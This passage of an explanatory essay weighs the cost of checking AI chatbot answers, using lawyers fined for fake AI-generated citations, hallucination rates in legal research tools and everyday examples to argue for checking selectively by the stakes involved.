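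These checks were cheap. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour takes five minutes to look up a case and read the relevant passage, which costs $25, and that this always exposes a fake. The Louisiana lawyer paid a fine of $1,000. To avoid a loss of that size, checking is worth the cost if more than one citation in 40 is fake. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a bankruptcy case in Alabama in which a large firm paid more than $55,000 towards its opponents' legal fees. For a loss of that size, the threshold drops to one citation in 2,200.

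The real loss can be even larger. The same article describes a New York case in which a party lost outright because its lawyer kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. But a lawyer who files a fake citation may never get caught, so the average loss to the lawyer is smaller than these examples suggest. That helps explain why some people skip the check, but it doesn't excuse them, because the mistake also burdens the opponent and the court.

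Specialist software reduces the risk, but its answers still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Newer tools may well do better, but *q* would have to fall very far before a $25 check was no longer worth its cost in a serious case.

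Courts have responded by requiring lawyers to check. One American appeals court, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". It fined two lawyers $15,000 each. Lawyers need to read a case as well as confirm that it exists, because a real case may not support the argument. Judges have also failed to check. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft it. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

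### Doubting everything, or doubting some claims more

One response to such cases is to be sceptical of everything an AI produces. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues for strong restraint in using generative AI in law, because it produces convincing fabrications and its fluency encourages professionals to rely on it too much.

The best argument for a blanket policy is that people are bad at telling which answers need checking. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants were no more likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. Knor and colleagues found that people check more when they already have doubts, but people don't doubt a wrong answer that sounds right.

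Doubting every answer can leave people worse off, though. If the man with the tax question also asks the chatbot 100 questions with £20 at stake in each, checking all the answers would cost him £1,000 and save him £90. Rejecting them all would cost less than checking them, but he would lose the benefit of the right ones. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and did slightly worse overall.

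The man can choose which answers to check without judging them by how they sound. He usually knows before he reads an answer what kind of question he asked, what he will do with the answer and how long it would take to check. So he can decide in advance to look up every tax rule he intends to rely on and not check answers to idle questions about history. The court's demand that lawyers read every case they cite is a similar policy. It covers every citation, where errors are serious and easy to find, but doesn't require lawyers to verify every suggestion an AI makes about wording.

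A fixed habit is also more reliable under time pressure than deciding afresh about each answer. The woman with toothache might leave the chatbot's explanation of how paracetamol works unchecked, because nothing she does depends on it, but always read the packet when she asks how many tablets she can take.
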